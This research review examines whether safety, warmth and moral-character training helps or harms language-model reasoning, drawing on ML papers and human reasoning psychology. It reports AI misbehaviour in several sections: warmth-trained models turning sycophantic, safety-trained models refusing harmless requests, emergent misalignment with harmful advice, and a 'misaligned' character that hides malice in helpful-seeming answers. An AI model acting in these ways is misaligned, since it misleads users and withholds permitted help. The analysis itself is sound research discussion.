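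| Angle α | Change in ability at the largest safety gain | Largest safety gain with ability unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | +0.5B | 0.87B |
| 90° | 0 | B |
| 120° | −0.5B | 0.87B |

When the safety and capability directions are 60° apart, they point partly the same way, and the safest model is also more capable. At 90°, safety training has no effect on capability. At 120°, the safest model is less capable, but developers can avoid this loss completely by giving up about 13% of the safety gain.

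Young does not always follow this sign convention. The paper describes the trade-off as "linear and unavoidable" when the angle is zero, but the formula then gives ΔS = ΔC, so safety and ability rise together. Under the paper's definitions, the unavoidable loss occurs at 180°, where the directions are opposite. The description would make sense for a dangerous ability that developers would want to remove, such as designing poisons.

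Young's "alignment tax rate" has a related problem. For a single ability, it equals cos²α, and squaring removes the sign. The rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, so it can't distinguish the bonus in the table from the tax. Anyone using it to predict the effect of safety training would also need to report cos α.

The formula describes the best possible result, and actual training can do much worse. In the experiment with restated refusals, the same model learned to refuse the same requests but lost either 39 or 9 points, depending on the wording. The angle between safety and reasoning can't explain that gap, because both versions taught the same kind of safety. The original wording probably moved the model a long way in directions unrelated to safety.

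Young also predicts that some taxes will shrink as models grow. A small model must fit many features into limited space, so safety and an unrelated ability may overlap by accident. A larger model has more room to separate them. Other overlaps reflect the tasks themselves and should persist. For example, persuading and manipulating people both require understanding what the listener believes.

The paper contains no measurements, and it assumes that safety training changes the model only slightly, which seems unlikely when the training halves the model's accuracy. It is useful here mainly for showing that safety training could, mathematically, either reduce or improve an ability. Finding out which happens for a particular model, ability and kind of safety requires measurement.

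### Methods that protect reasoning

The geometric account suggests that forbidding any movement in the ability direction would avoid a tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this principle. The method runs general tasks through the original model and records the inputs that reach each layer. If K is those inputs and W is the layer's weights, the layer's output is WK. The method allows only weight changes Δ for which ΔK = 0, so (W + Δ)K = WK and the output for those tasks stays the same.

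Suppose a layer receives three numbers, and general tasks use only the first two while the third is always zero. The method can then change the weights attached to the third number, which will affect only requests for which that number is not zero. In practice few inputs are exactly zero, so Niu and colleagues treat very small values as zero, which makes the protection of general tasks approximate. The protection also depends on how well the recorded tasks represent everything the model can do.

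They report almost no loss on seven general benchmarks for two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Young, summarizing their results, puts the losses below 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in mathematics and coding, which are more relevant to reasoning than the rest.

*SAVeR²* takes a less restrictive approach. It mixes safety problems with mathematics, coding and general questions, and compares the parameter change that would improve safety with the one that would improve reasoning. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change. Otherwise, it leaves the safety change alone. For example, if the reasoning change is (1, 0) and the safety change is (−1, 2), the method replaces the safety change with (0, 2).

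The table shows the averages, in per cent, that *SAVeR²* reports for three DeepSeek reasoning models. The ability tests cover mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Model size | Ability before | Ability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | 30.98 | 82.66 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 44.03 | 92.80 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | 60.80 | 94.28 |

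(The paper prints 65.80 for the safety of the original 14-billion model, but its individual scores average 60.80.)

Some individual scores changed more than these averages. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.76% to 33.73% on the coding test LiveCodeBench, while its mathematics scores held steady. After safety fine-tuning, the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.63% to 85.29% on MMLU.

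Refusals of harmless requests also rose. On three sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% on average. After training with *SAVeR²*, it refused 22.33%, even though the training included harmless examples to prevent such refusals. Without those examples, it refused 47.67%.

Mao and colleagues limited the damage by changing less of the text. They found that unsafe answers often occur when a model identifies a request as harmful but then generates a reason to answer it, such as that someone asking how to build a bomb might be a student. Their method has the model rewrite the steps where this happens, or add a check after them. The three Qwen3 models lost 0.3 to 2.2 points on average, while their rates of unsafe answers fell from about 40% to between 6% and 11%. Since the model writes the corrections itself, the result also fits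 the evidence that familiar text does less damage.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, went further and used no example answers. They noticed that chat models with some safety training usually generate refusals to harmful requests with more confidence than they generate compliant answers. Their method, SIRL, has a model write several answers to each prompt and uses reinforcement learning to make the most confident ones more likely, which for harmful prompts are mostly refusals.

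The paper compares SIRL with three standard methods. The next table shows the results for two of the four chat models it tested. MATH-500 scores are the percentage of problems answered correctly, and safety scores are the percentage of jailbreak attempts that failed.

| Safety training | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, safety | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
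| None added | 49.0 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.6 | 88.3 | 31.8 | 86.6 |
| DPO | 46.4 | 98.2 | 76.0 | 96.0 |
| RLHF | 49.8 | 87.8 | 77.8 | 90.4 |
| SIRL | 51.2 | 99.1 | 78.6 | 99.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced Qwen's accuracy in mathematics by more than half and improved its safety less than any other method. RLHF and SIRL, which both train on the model's own answers, preserved its accuracy. This agrees well with the findings on forgetting, although the models tested were ordinary chat models rather than reasoning models.

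SIRL also penalizes the model for moving too far from the original model. When Shen and colleagues weakened this penalty, the model resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a test of general reasoning and 3.7 on a coding test. During long training, mathematics scores rose at first, but the model later became more conservative and sometimes refused harmless questions.

### Whether any of this is a gain

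Several of these methods can make a model much safer with little or no loss on reasoning benchmarks. This is good evidence that safety training doesn't have to weaken reasoning, even when it comes after reasoning training. To establish that safety training improves reasoning, researchers would also have to show that the model reasons better than a matched control.

*SAVeR²* reports average gains of 1.45 points for the smallest of the three models in its table and 0.49 for the largest. But the training also included mathematics and coding problems, which could raise scores even if the safety training contributed nothing. When the researchers left the reasoning problems out, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 fell from 93.06% to 90.60%, below the original model's 92.80%. The paper's theory compares each safety update with an update for reasoning alone. A model trained only on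 reasoning throughout would be the right control, but the main results compare the method only with the original model and with other kinds of safety training.

The results for SIRL look more like a gain. Three of the four models improved on MATH-500, by between 0.1 and 2.2 points, and the fourth lost 0.8. On AMC, another set of competition problems, three improved by 3.7 to 4.9 points and one stayed the same. The researchers also ran a control with random rewards, in which Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.6% on MATH-500, against 51.2% with SIRL. The paper calls the effect of random rewards negligible, but Qwen2.5-3B lost 5.6 points with them, so the training process can affect mathematical performance by itself.

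SIRL rewards models for confidence rather than for obeying a moral rule. The paper cites earlier work in which rewarding a model's confidence improved its mathematics and coding without any safety aim. Here the same reward produces refusals because the prompts are harmful and the models had already learned to refuse such requests. To credit the safety content with the gain in mathematics, researchers would have to show that confidence training on harmful prompts raises scores more than the same training on harmless ones.

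Null-space training is even less likely to improve reasoning. It preserves ability by keeping the model's processing of general tasks unchanged, which prevents improvements as well as losses. If the angle between safety and reasoning were 60°, ordinary safety training could in principle improve both, but null-space training would miss the reasoning gain and some of the safety gain.

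## How moral and social traits affect other judgements

Training a model to have a trait such as warmth can change its answers to questions unrelated to that trait. In Young's geometric account, this could happen when the internal directions for two qualities partly overlap, because training that moves a model along one also moves it along the other.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' internal activity before and after training that taught them narrow bad behaviour. The change in activity on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the change on the broader test prompts. We can't tell from this overlap alone whether other judgements will get better or worse.

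### Warmth training

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute ran the best-controlled experiment on a single trait. They trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) to sound warmer, and reported the results in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The figures below come from the revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026).

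The training data came from 3,667 answers in 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite each answer to add empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, while keeping the meaning and the facts the same. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten answers and asked it factual questions in ordinary conversation.

Warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that allowed for differences between models and tasks. The paper's abstract gives larger increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and harder versions of the questions.

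The harder versions added a personal remark or a false belief. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Warm models were also more prone to sycophancy, which means affirming what the user says whether or not it is correct. For example, if the user asked for the capital of France and added that it was probably London, a warm model was more likely to agree. False beliefs raised the warm models' errors by 11 points relative to the originals.

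Like most of the evidence in this debate, this result compares models before and after training, so the fine-tuning itself, rather than the warmth, might have caused the extra errors. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. (The 2025 preprint had this control for only the first two.) The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were lower than the warm models' throughout, and significantly lower in 79% of the conditions.

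This comparison is close to a matched control. The warm and cold versions of Qwen-32b and Llama-70b were trained on the same questions, with the same settings and supposedly the same facts, so neither the subject matter nor the amount of training can explain the gap. Warm answers were shorter, but length explains little of the gap, since adjusting for it only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

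The control has some weaknesses. GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for the cold training than for the warm. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals, so some of the warm answers may have softened the facts as well as the tone. Cold answers were also more direct, which might itself improve accuracy. A third set of answers, paraphrased without changing the tone, would separate the effects of warmth and directness.

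The effect on reasoning was much smaller. Warm models scored about the same as the originals on GSM8K and MMLU, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. These results don't show that warmth affects facts but not reasoning, because the questions also differed in form. The researchers made the medical exam questions conversational, so that "a 15-year-old boy" might become "my brother", but left MMLU and GSM8K in their usual format. Warmth may reduce accuracy mainly when a question looks like part of a conversation.

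Warmth is also different from morality. Ibrahim and colleagues define it as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions, and a con artist can be warm in that sense. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model answered yes, while the warm model replied that there were many differing opinions. Few moral theories would count that change as an improvement in character. The experiment shows that a pleasant social trait can make a model less accurate, which is a reason to doubt that good traits always come together, but it didn't test a moral constraint.

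### When moral value distorts other kinds of value

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models distinguish between kinds of good that people rarely confuse, such as a good deed, a good sentence and a good watch.

The grammar test used 68 sentences in which moral and grammatical quality varied independently. One sentence described donating a kidney to a stranger, and another selling counterfeit cancer medicine to desperate patients. Each appeared in a correct version and in versions with more and more mistakes. Separate groups of native English speakers rated the sentences for morality and for grammar, with an average of 41 ratings per sentence. Seven models then gave both kinds of rating.

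To test price judgements, the researchers put an ordinary object in the background of a good or bad deed. For example, the nurse at a kidney donation might be wearing a $25 Casio watch or a $7,500 Omega. The models rated the object's monetary value, and the researchers compared these ratings with its retail price.

The table gives the correlations between each model's moral ratings and its other ratings. Ideally both would be near zero, because the sentences varied the qualities independently. A dash means the paper gives no comparable figure.

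| Rater | Morality and grammar | Morality and price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.05 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.08 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.07 | – |

GPT-3.5's moral and grammatical ratings had a correlation of 0.58, so they shared about a third of their variation (0.58² ≈ 0.34). On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77, and that of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water 9.29. Mistakes in grammar, however, hardly affected moral ratings. Reducing the influence of the models' moral representation brought their grammar and price ratings closer to the correct ones.

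The grammar result is more convincing than the price result. The price test has no human ratings, and its instructions asked for the value of "the purchasable good involved in the scenario". In the sentence about counterfeit medicine, that could mean the medicine rather than the clock beside it, and fake medicine is worth very little. The task was probably confusing for other reasons too, since even GPT-4o mini, whose price ratings were unrelated to morality, matched the true prices only loosely (0.48).

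This is evidence that moral content can interfere with an unrelated judgement, but it is weaker evidence against moral training. Cho and colleagues found the same overlap inside base models, which have not been trained as assistants. They suggest that everyday language is partly responsible, because the word "good" covers many kinds of value. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose developers trained them extensively to behave well, kept grammar and morality about as separate as people did. If moral training caused the confusion, we would expect these models to show more of it.

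### Does bad character lower ability?

When models trained to behave badly also lose ability, people sometimes take this as a sign that morality supports intelligence. Much of the research on such models concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly on one narrow task also behaves badly on unrelated ones. In the best-known case, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as advising users to electrocute themselves.

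In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause this. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on questions outside the training subject. They also measured ability with school science questions, GSM8K and an instruction-following test.

The table shows averages over all datasets. The misbehaviour figure is the increase in misbehaviour divided by the largest increase possible. A model that went from misbehaving on 20% of questions to 60% would score (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

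| Model | Increase in misbehaviour | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Five of the eight models scored slightly higher after learning to misbehave, although Qwen3.8-27B had barely learned it. The two smaller Gemma 3 models became misaligned to almost the same degree, but the larger one gained 1.3 points and the other, a third of its size, lost 5.9. Something other than misalignment must explain most of that difference, and it may be that small models are easier to damage.

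Ministral-3-14B fits the theory better, since it misbehaved the most and lost the most ability. But the loss of ability could have caused the misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues flag this result because they count false statements as misbehaviour, and a less capable model will make more of them.

The bad content caused the misbehaviour. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly misbehaved. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same contrast between bad and good advice for GPT-4o. It also reports that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to completely suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. That looks more like a switch between behaviours the model already had than lasting damage. However, Domingues and colleagues' main results on ability compare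 the misaligned models only with the original models. Comparing them with the controls would show whether bad answers reduce ability more than good answers to the same prompts.

*Open Character Training* comes closer to such a test. It gave three small models different characters using the same procedure, which combined written principles, preference training and self-description. The "flourishing" character is candid and puts humanity's welfare first, the "loving" one is gentle and supportive, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in apparently helpful advice. The table shows the paper's percentage scores, averaged over five multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense.

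| Character | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.2 | 61.3 | 55.0 |
| Flourishing | 58.7 | 62.8 | 56.0 |
| Loving | 59.9 | 62.3 | 56.6 |
| Misaligned | 51.1 | 57.4 | 51.5 |

The good characters outscored the misaligned one by 4.5 to 8.8 points. This doesn't show that morality makes a model more capable, because the misaligned character was trained to give wrong answers. Its written principles included giving plausible information that would mislead people, and many of its training examples were subtly wrong answers. Training a model on bad arithmetic would also make it give more wrong answers. The losses were largest on tests that rely on factual knowledge. On the science test ARC Challenge, the misaligned Llama scored 14.1 points below the flourishing one, while the gap on each of the two commonsense tests was under 3 points.

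The good characters' small gains over the original models don't show that good character improves reasoning either. Most of Qwen's improvement came from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where the flourishing character raised the score from 59.5% to 70.2% and the misaligned character raised it to 67.2%. Gemma's scores follow the same pattern on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Since the misaligned character also improved these scores, most of the benefit evidently came from the training procedure.

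Pushing a model's internal activity strongly in any direction may also damage the model. Persona vectors are directions that correspond to character traits, and researchers can steer a model by pushing its activity along one as it writes. *Open Character Training* reports that 2025 work on persona vectors by Chen and others found that MMLU scores fell as the push grew stronger. Steering can cause damage even when the trait isn't a vice. *Open Character Training* describes a Llama model steered towards sarcasm, whose reply to a question about vaccines broke down into capital letters and one enormous hyphenated word. The same model gave a coherent answer when it was trained to be sarcastic, so the method mattered more than the trait.

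Researchers would need to compare a wicked character with a harmless but equally unusual one to separate the effects of immorality from those of disruption. *Open Character Training* also created poetic, sarcastic and remorseful characters that could have been used for this comparison, but it ran the ability tests only on the three characters in the table.

Even if a better experiment did find a loss caused by immorality, it wouldn't follow that moral training produces a gain. The original models had already learned to be fairly helpful and honest, so they may have much more to lose from becoming immoral than to gain from further moral training. The Llama results show this asymmetry, with the misaligned character lowering scores by 10.1 points and the two good ones also lowering them slightly, by 2.4 and 1.3.

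### Honesty and flattery

If any moral trait improves reasoning, it is most likely honesty, because reasoning well requires following the evidence even when the conclusion is unwelcome. But honesty does not guarantee accuracy, because an honest model reports the answer its own processing supports, and that answer may be wrong.

Suppose a model can work out 80 of 100 answers but abandons ten of them when the user suggests something else. It scores 70. Perfect honesty would raise its score to 80 without any improvement in its reasoning. Honesty could also lower a score. If the other 20 questions have four options each, a model that guesses would get about five of them right, while one that admits it doesn't know would get none.

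The experiment on warmth is relevant to the first of these effects. Training that increased flattery made answers less accurate, while the cold training, which favoured directness, left accuracy roughly unchanged or improved it. However, Ibrahim and colleagues added only false beliefs to their questions, so a model that contradicted every user would do very well on their test but give wrong answers whenever a user was right. Tests of training against flattery must therefore include true beliefs too.

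*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tried to reduce flattery in Gemma and Qwen models by steering them, without training, towards critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge. In Gemma, the selected roles reduced flattery on average 68% as much as a standard method aimed directly at it, and in Qwen 98% as much. The sceptic and the judge added no errors on a set of 16 facts. This is only weak reassurance, because a method that corrupted one fact in ten would still pass such a test about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). The paper acknowledges that it did not test general ability.

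The flourishing character in *Open Character Training* is a more direct test, since its principles include telling hard truths. Training in this character lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, from 54.7% to 47.9% for Qwen and from 45.9% to 42.9% for Llama, and raised it by 0.6 points for Gemma. A commitment to candour therefore did not reliably make these models more accurate. The loving character did about as well or better on all three models, although warmth training had made errors on TruthfulQA more common in the Oxford experiment. The format may explain the difference, because *Open Character Training* scored the probabilities of fixed answers and the Oxford experiment scored free conversation.

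*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on true or wrong versions of a fact about Brexit, and did the same with the German Cannabis Act. Training on the wrong versions, which contradicted what the model would otherwise have said, made it misaligned and modestly worse at following instructions. However, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within about one point of the original. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that honesty and ability rise and fall together, though MMLU requires only a single letter as an answer, and a test with long chains of thought might have found more damage.

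## Why human moral thinking is a weak guide

The idea that morality could improve a model's reasoning seems plausible partly because of how people think. Robbery usually doesn't occur to an honest person who is short of money, so they don't have to reject it. People are also much better at noticing that someone has broken a rule than at testing an abstract statement of the same logical form. Moral rules therefore seem to guide human thought from the start, as well as ruling out some actions at the end. A model that learned such rules might reason better in the same way.

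Psychologists have good evidence for parts of this analogy, but much of that evidence is not about morality, and some of it shows moral commitments interfering with reasoning.

### Wason's cards

In Peter Wason's selection task (1966), four cards show A, B, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To test the claim that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back, you have to turn over A, which might have an odd number behind it, and 7, which might have a vowel. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, because the claim allows an even number behind any letter. *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas* (Cheng and Holyoak, 1985) reports that fewer than 10% of college students typically solve such problems. A common mistake is to choose A and 4.

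*The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) includes a much easier version. You are a bouncer in a Boston bar, and anyone who drinks beer must be over 20. The cards describe four customers: one is drinking beer, one is drinking Coke, one is 25 and one is 16. Most people see that they need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, although the logic is the same as before.

Familiarity with bars might explain the difference, so Cheng and Holyoak wrote a permission rule without familiar details. They gave it to 44 students at the University of Michigan, along with an arbitrary rule about cards. The percentages below cover only the problem each student saw first.

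| | Arbitrary rule | Permission rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A card with an A on one side must have a 4 on the other | Anyone who takes action A must first satisfy precondition P |
| Cards | A; B; 4; 7 | Took action A; did not take it; fulfilled P; did not fulfil P |
| Correct choice | A; 7 | Took action A; did not fulfil P |
| Students who solved it | 19% | 61% |

Cheng and Holyoak's explanation is that people learn a general set of rules about permission from everyday life, which they call a permission schema:

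1. If you take the action, you must satisfy the precondition.
2. If you don't take the action, you need not satisfy it.
3. If you satisfy the precondition, you may take the action.
4. If you don't satisfy the precondition, you must not take the action.

The fourth rule shows people directly that they need to check the 16-year-old. In the arbitrary version, students have to work out for themselves that a card without an even number must not have a vowel, and few do. The schema gives people a ready-made inference for one kind of problem rather than making them more logical.

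A permission rule can also help people reason when its purpose isn't moral. In another experiment, 170 students in Michigan and Hong Kong checked whether sealed letters carried a 20-cent stamp. Hong Kong had recently had a similar postal rule, and students there did well without any explanation. Michigan students did significantly better when the problem explained that the post office wanted more profit from personal mail, which is a commercial purpose. An explanation helped both groups with a second rule, which required passengers entering a country to have had a cholera inoculation. The purpose of that rule, protecting travellers from disease, is arguably moral.

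Cosmides' theory is closer to morality. She argues that natural selection gave people mental procedures for social exchange, in which someone may take a benefit only if they meet a requirement. Such cooperation can evolve only if people can detect cheaters. She reports that all eight of her critical tests supported her theory over the permission schema and over explanations based on familiarity.

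If Cosmides is right, though, the analogy with models is weaker. The procedures she describes evolved for catching cheats and are specific to that kind of problem, so they would give us no reason to expect better reasoning in areas such as algebra. She also argues that they sometimes depart from formal logic because that is more useful.

*Pragmatic Reasoning With a Point of View* (Holyoak and Cheng, 1995) discusses experiments in which people made logically wrong choices because of whose side they took. Suppose a shop promises free delivery to anyone who spends £50. A customer would look for people who spent £50 and still paid for delivery, while the owner would look for people who spent less and got free delivery. Only the customer's search matches the literal logic of the promise. People seem to look for the violation that matters to them, which is sometimes the logically correct one.

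Researchers still dispute what these results mean. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Reasoning about Social Exchange* claims that 20 years of experiments have ruled out every alternative explanation its researchers know of. *A cheater-detection module?* calls interpretations like the Center's dubious. It points out that people fail when they test a descriptive rule ("if P, then Q") and succeed when they check a rule about what someone must do. These tasks differ because a counterexample can show that a descriptive rule is false, whereas a drinking law remains in force even when teenagers break it.

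Noveck and O'Brien (1996), in *To What Extent Do Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas Affect Performance*, objected that the abstract permission problem had more extra detail than Wason's standard one. The wording of Cheng and Holyoak's two problems supports this objection. In the permission version, the student plays an authority who checks regulations, and the rule is restated in other words. The card version has neither feature, and restating a rule could help whatever the rule is about.

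Cheng and Holyoak mention only briefly the result most relevant to whether morality improves reasoning elsewhere. About 9 of 23 students (39%) solved the arbitrary problem after working on the permission problem, compared with about 4 of 21 (19%) who saw the arbitrary one first. The effect of order did not approach statistical significance, so this is weak evidence that thinking about permissions improves logic in general. Even a reliable effect might only mean that some students noticed the two problems had the same form.

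### Options that never come to mind

The robbery example has better experimental support. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) asked people to read short stories about someone with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and judge whether various actions were possible. The 144 actions included ordinary ones (taking a taxi), physically impossible ones (levitating), immoral ones (hijacking a car) and irrational ones (selling the car for a ride). Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, while the rest could take time to reflect.

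*By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips' own summary in TheScienceBreaker, states that people called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time under time pressure, but rarely after reflection. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives higher figures for immoral actions, with people calling as many as half of them impossible under time pressure and a quarter after reflection.

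Phillips and Cushman's explanation is that nobody can consider every possible action, so people save effort by ignoring those unlikely to be worth taking. We can call this the pruning argument. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviewed research on several kinds of thinking and found that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable.

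Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the basic effect in a registered report, for which a journal reviews the methods before the researchers collect their data. They also found that the effect depends on how immoral the action is (killing a person or torturing a child, for example). They expected the effect to change in stories about war, where killing enemy combatants is permissible, but it did not change as they predicted.

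The experiment measured what participants called possible, not whether ignoring immoral options led them to better or even faster decisions. Participants treated irrational actions, as well as immoral ones, as impossible, so morality may be only one of the signs people use to recognise a poor option. Hijacking a car is possible, so the quick answers that called it impossible were literally wrong, even if they were useful.

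Excluding immoral options from thought can also be dangerous. Phillips explains in *The impossibility of immorality* (Medical Xpress, 2017) that people need a second way of thinking, without moral limits, to foresee what others might do to them. A lock designer, for example, needs to be able to imagine theft.

The effect of speed also seems to be specific to judgements of possibility. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* found no significant effect of time pressure on judgements of moral repugnance. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes three experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which people who thought about reasons for their choices were more sensitive to moral norms than people who relied on intuition. However, this is an effect of reasoning on morality, and the analogy depends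 on the reverse effect.

### When values forbid a thought

Moral commitments can also discourage people from thinking. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important and therefore refuses to compare with ordinary goods.

In one of their experiments, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. Some read that he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other needs, such as equipment and salaries. They felt more outrage when Robert thought about this for a long time than when he decided quickly (4.48 against 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Others read that he had to choose which of two dying children would get the only liver. They felt less outrage when he thought for a long time than when he decided quickly (3.18 against 4.37).

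The readers judged the director for deliberating as well as for the decision. A director who wanted their approval would have a reason not to work out what else the million dollars could do, even though spending it elsewhere might save other patients. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) adds that these limits are less rigid than they look, because people often accept such a trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic.

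Tetlock and colleagues also studied "forbidden base rates", statistics that someone refuses to use on moral grounds. Volunteers played insurance agents and set the price of a fire policy for a home in a high-risk area. Each year, fire damaged 1 in 100 houses there, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the safest area. To make a fair profit, the company needed to charge about $1,000 per policy in the high-risk area and $100 in the safest. Some volunteers then learned that 70% of the people in the high-risk area were Black, compared with 10% in the safest. These volunteers could then change their price.

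Of the volunteers whom a questionnaire had classed as racial liberals, 27 of 52 lowered their price, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Eleven people, nine of them conservatives, raised theirs. Refusing to use the statistic therefore depended on whether a person held racial equality as a sacred value, and was not a general human reaction.

The liberals may not have reasoned badly. The instructions allowed agents to charge everyone the same, and the company would still make a fair profit at $430 per policy, so lowering the price was a legitimate choice. In a related experiment about an insurance executive, liberals agreed more than others that using such statistics was wrong, but they were not significantly more likely to deny that the figures were accurate. They apparently refused to act on a number they still believed, which is less harmful to reasoning than believing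 a false one.

The paper's last experiment, on religion, comes closer to showing a distortion of judgement. Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to reject speculation that applied ordinary psychology to the Bible, such as the idea that Jesus would have formed a different personality if Joseph had left Mary to raise him alone. However, they may have rejected it because of their beliefs about Jesus, not because a moral rule stopped them from considering it.

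### Emotional signals

Some people who argue that good decisions need more than logic also cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on brain damage. In the 1990s, Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Many of these patients did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions in their own lives.

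The researchers tested the patients with a gambling game in which players drew cards from four decks. Two decks offered large wins but even larger losses over time. Healthy players gradually learned to avoid those decks, and they began to sweat slightly before drawing from them. The patients kept choosing the bad decks and did not sweat beforehand. Damasio proposed that bodily signals, which he called somatic markers, steer people away from bad options before they finish reasoning about them.

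Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players of the same game more closely. Those who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, so conscious knowledge might explain their choices without bodily signals.

Even if Damasio is right, his finding is about emotion, not morality. Drawing from a losing deck is unwise but not immoral, and somatic markers would help a burglar decide which house to avoid as much as they would help anyone else.

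### Content effects in language models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found that language models, like people, solved Wason's card problem more often when the rule described a realistic situation than when it was arbitrary. They tested models that predate long chains of thought, so the gap may well be smaller in current reasoning models.

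This similarity doesn't support the claim that moral training improves reasoning, because the rule is part of the problem and doesn't constrain whoever solves it. A bouncer who takes bribes can still pick the right cards. Experiments on content effects change the problem and keep the solver the same, so they don't test whether putting moral constraints on the solver improves its reasoning.

A simpler explanation for the models' results is that their training text contains many sentences about age limits, tickets and licences, and very few about vowels on the backs of cards. Familiar content could then help even a model with no moral training.

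### How models differ from people

Even where morality helps people think, a model may lack the conditions that make this possible. Children learn norms and reasoning together, and their ideas of what is wrong and what is impossible develop side by side. Shtulman and Phillips (2018) found that young children often judged socially abnormal events, such as lying to a parent, to be impossible. They concluded that young children clearly distinguish abnormal events from ordinary ones, but not one kind of abnormal event from another. A model, however, often receives its moral training only after it has learned to reason.

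Developers can introduce values earlier, which is a closer match to childhood, but the pretraining experiments described above found no clear gain in ability.

People also ignore some options because they are short of time and memory. In Phillips and Cushman's experiment, participants judged far fewer immoral actions to be impossible when they had time to reflect. Models have limits too, since every token requires computation, but a reasoning model can write thousands of words about a single question. Through reinforcement learning on checkable answers, it has also learned which approaches tend to succeed. It probably ignores most bad approaches to a mathematics problem, but it can learn to do so without moral training.

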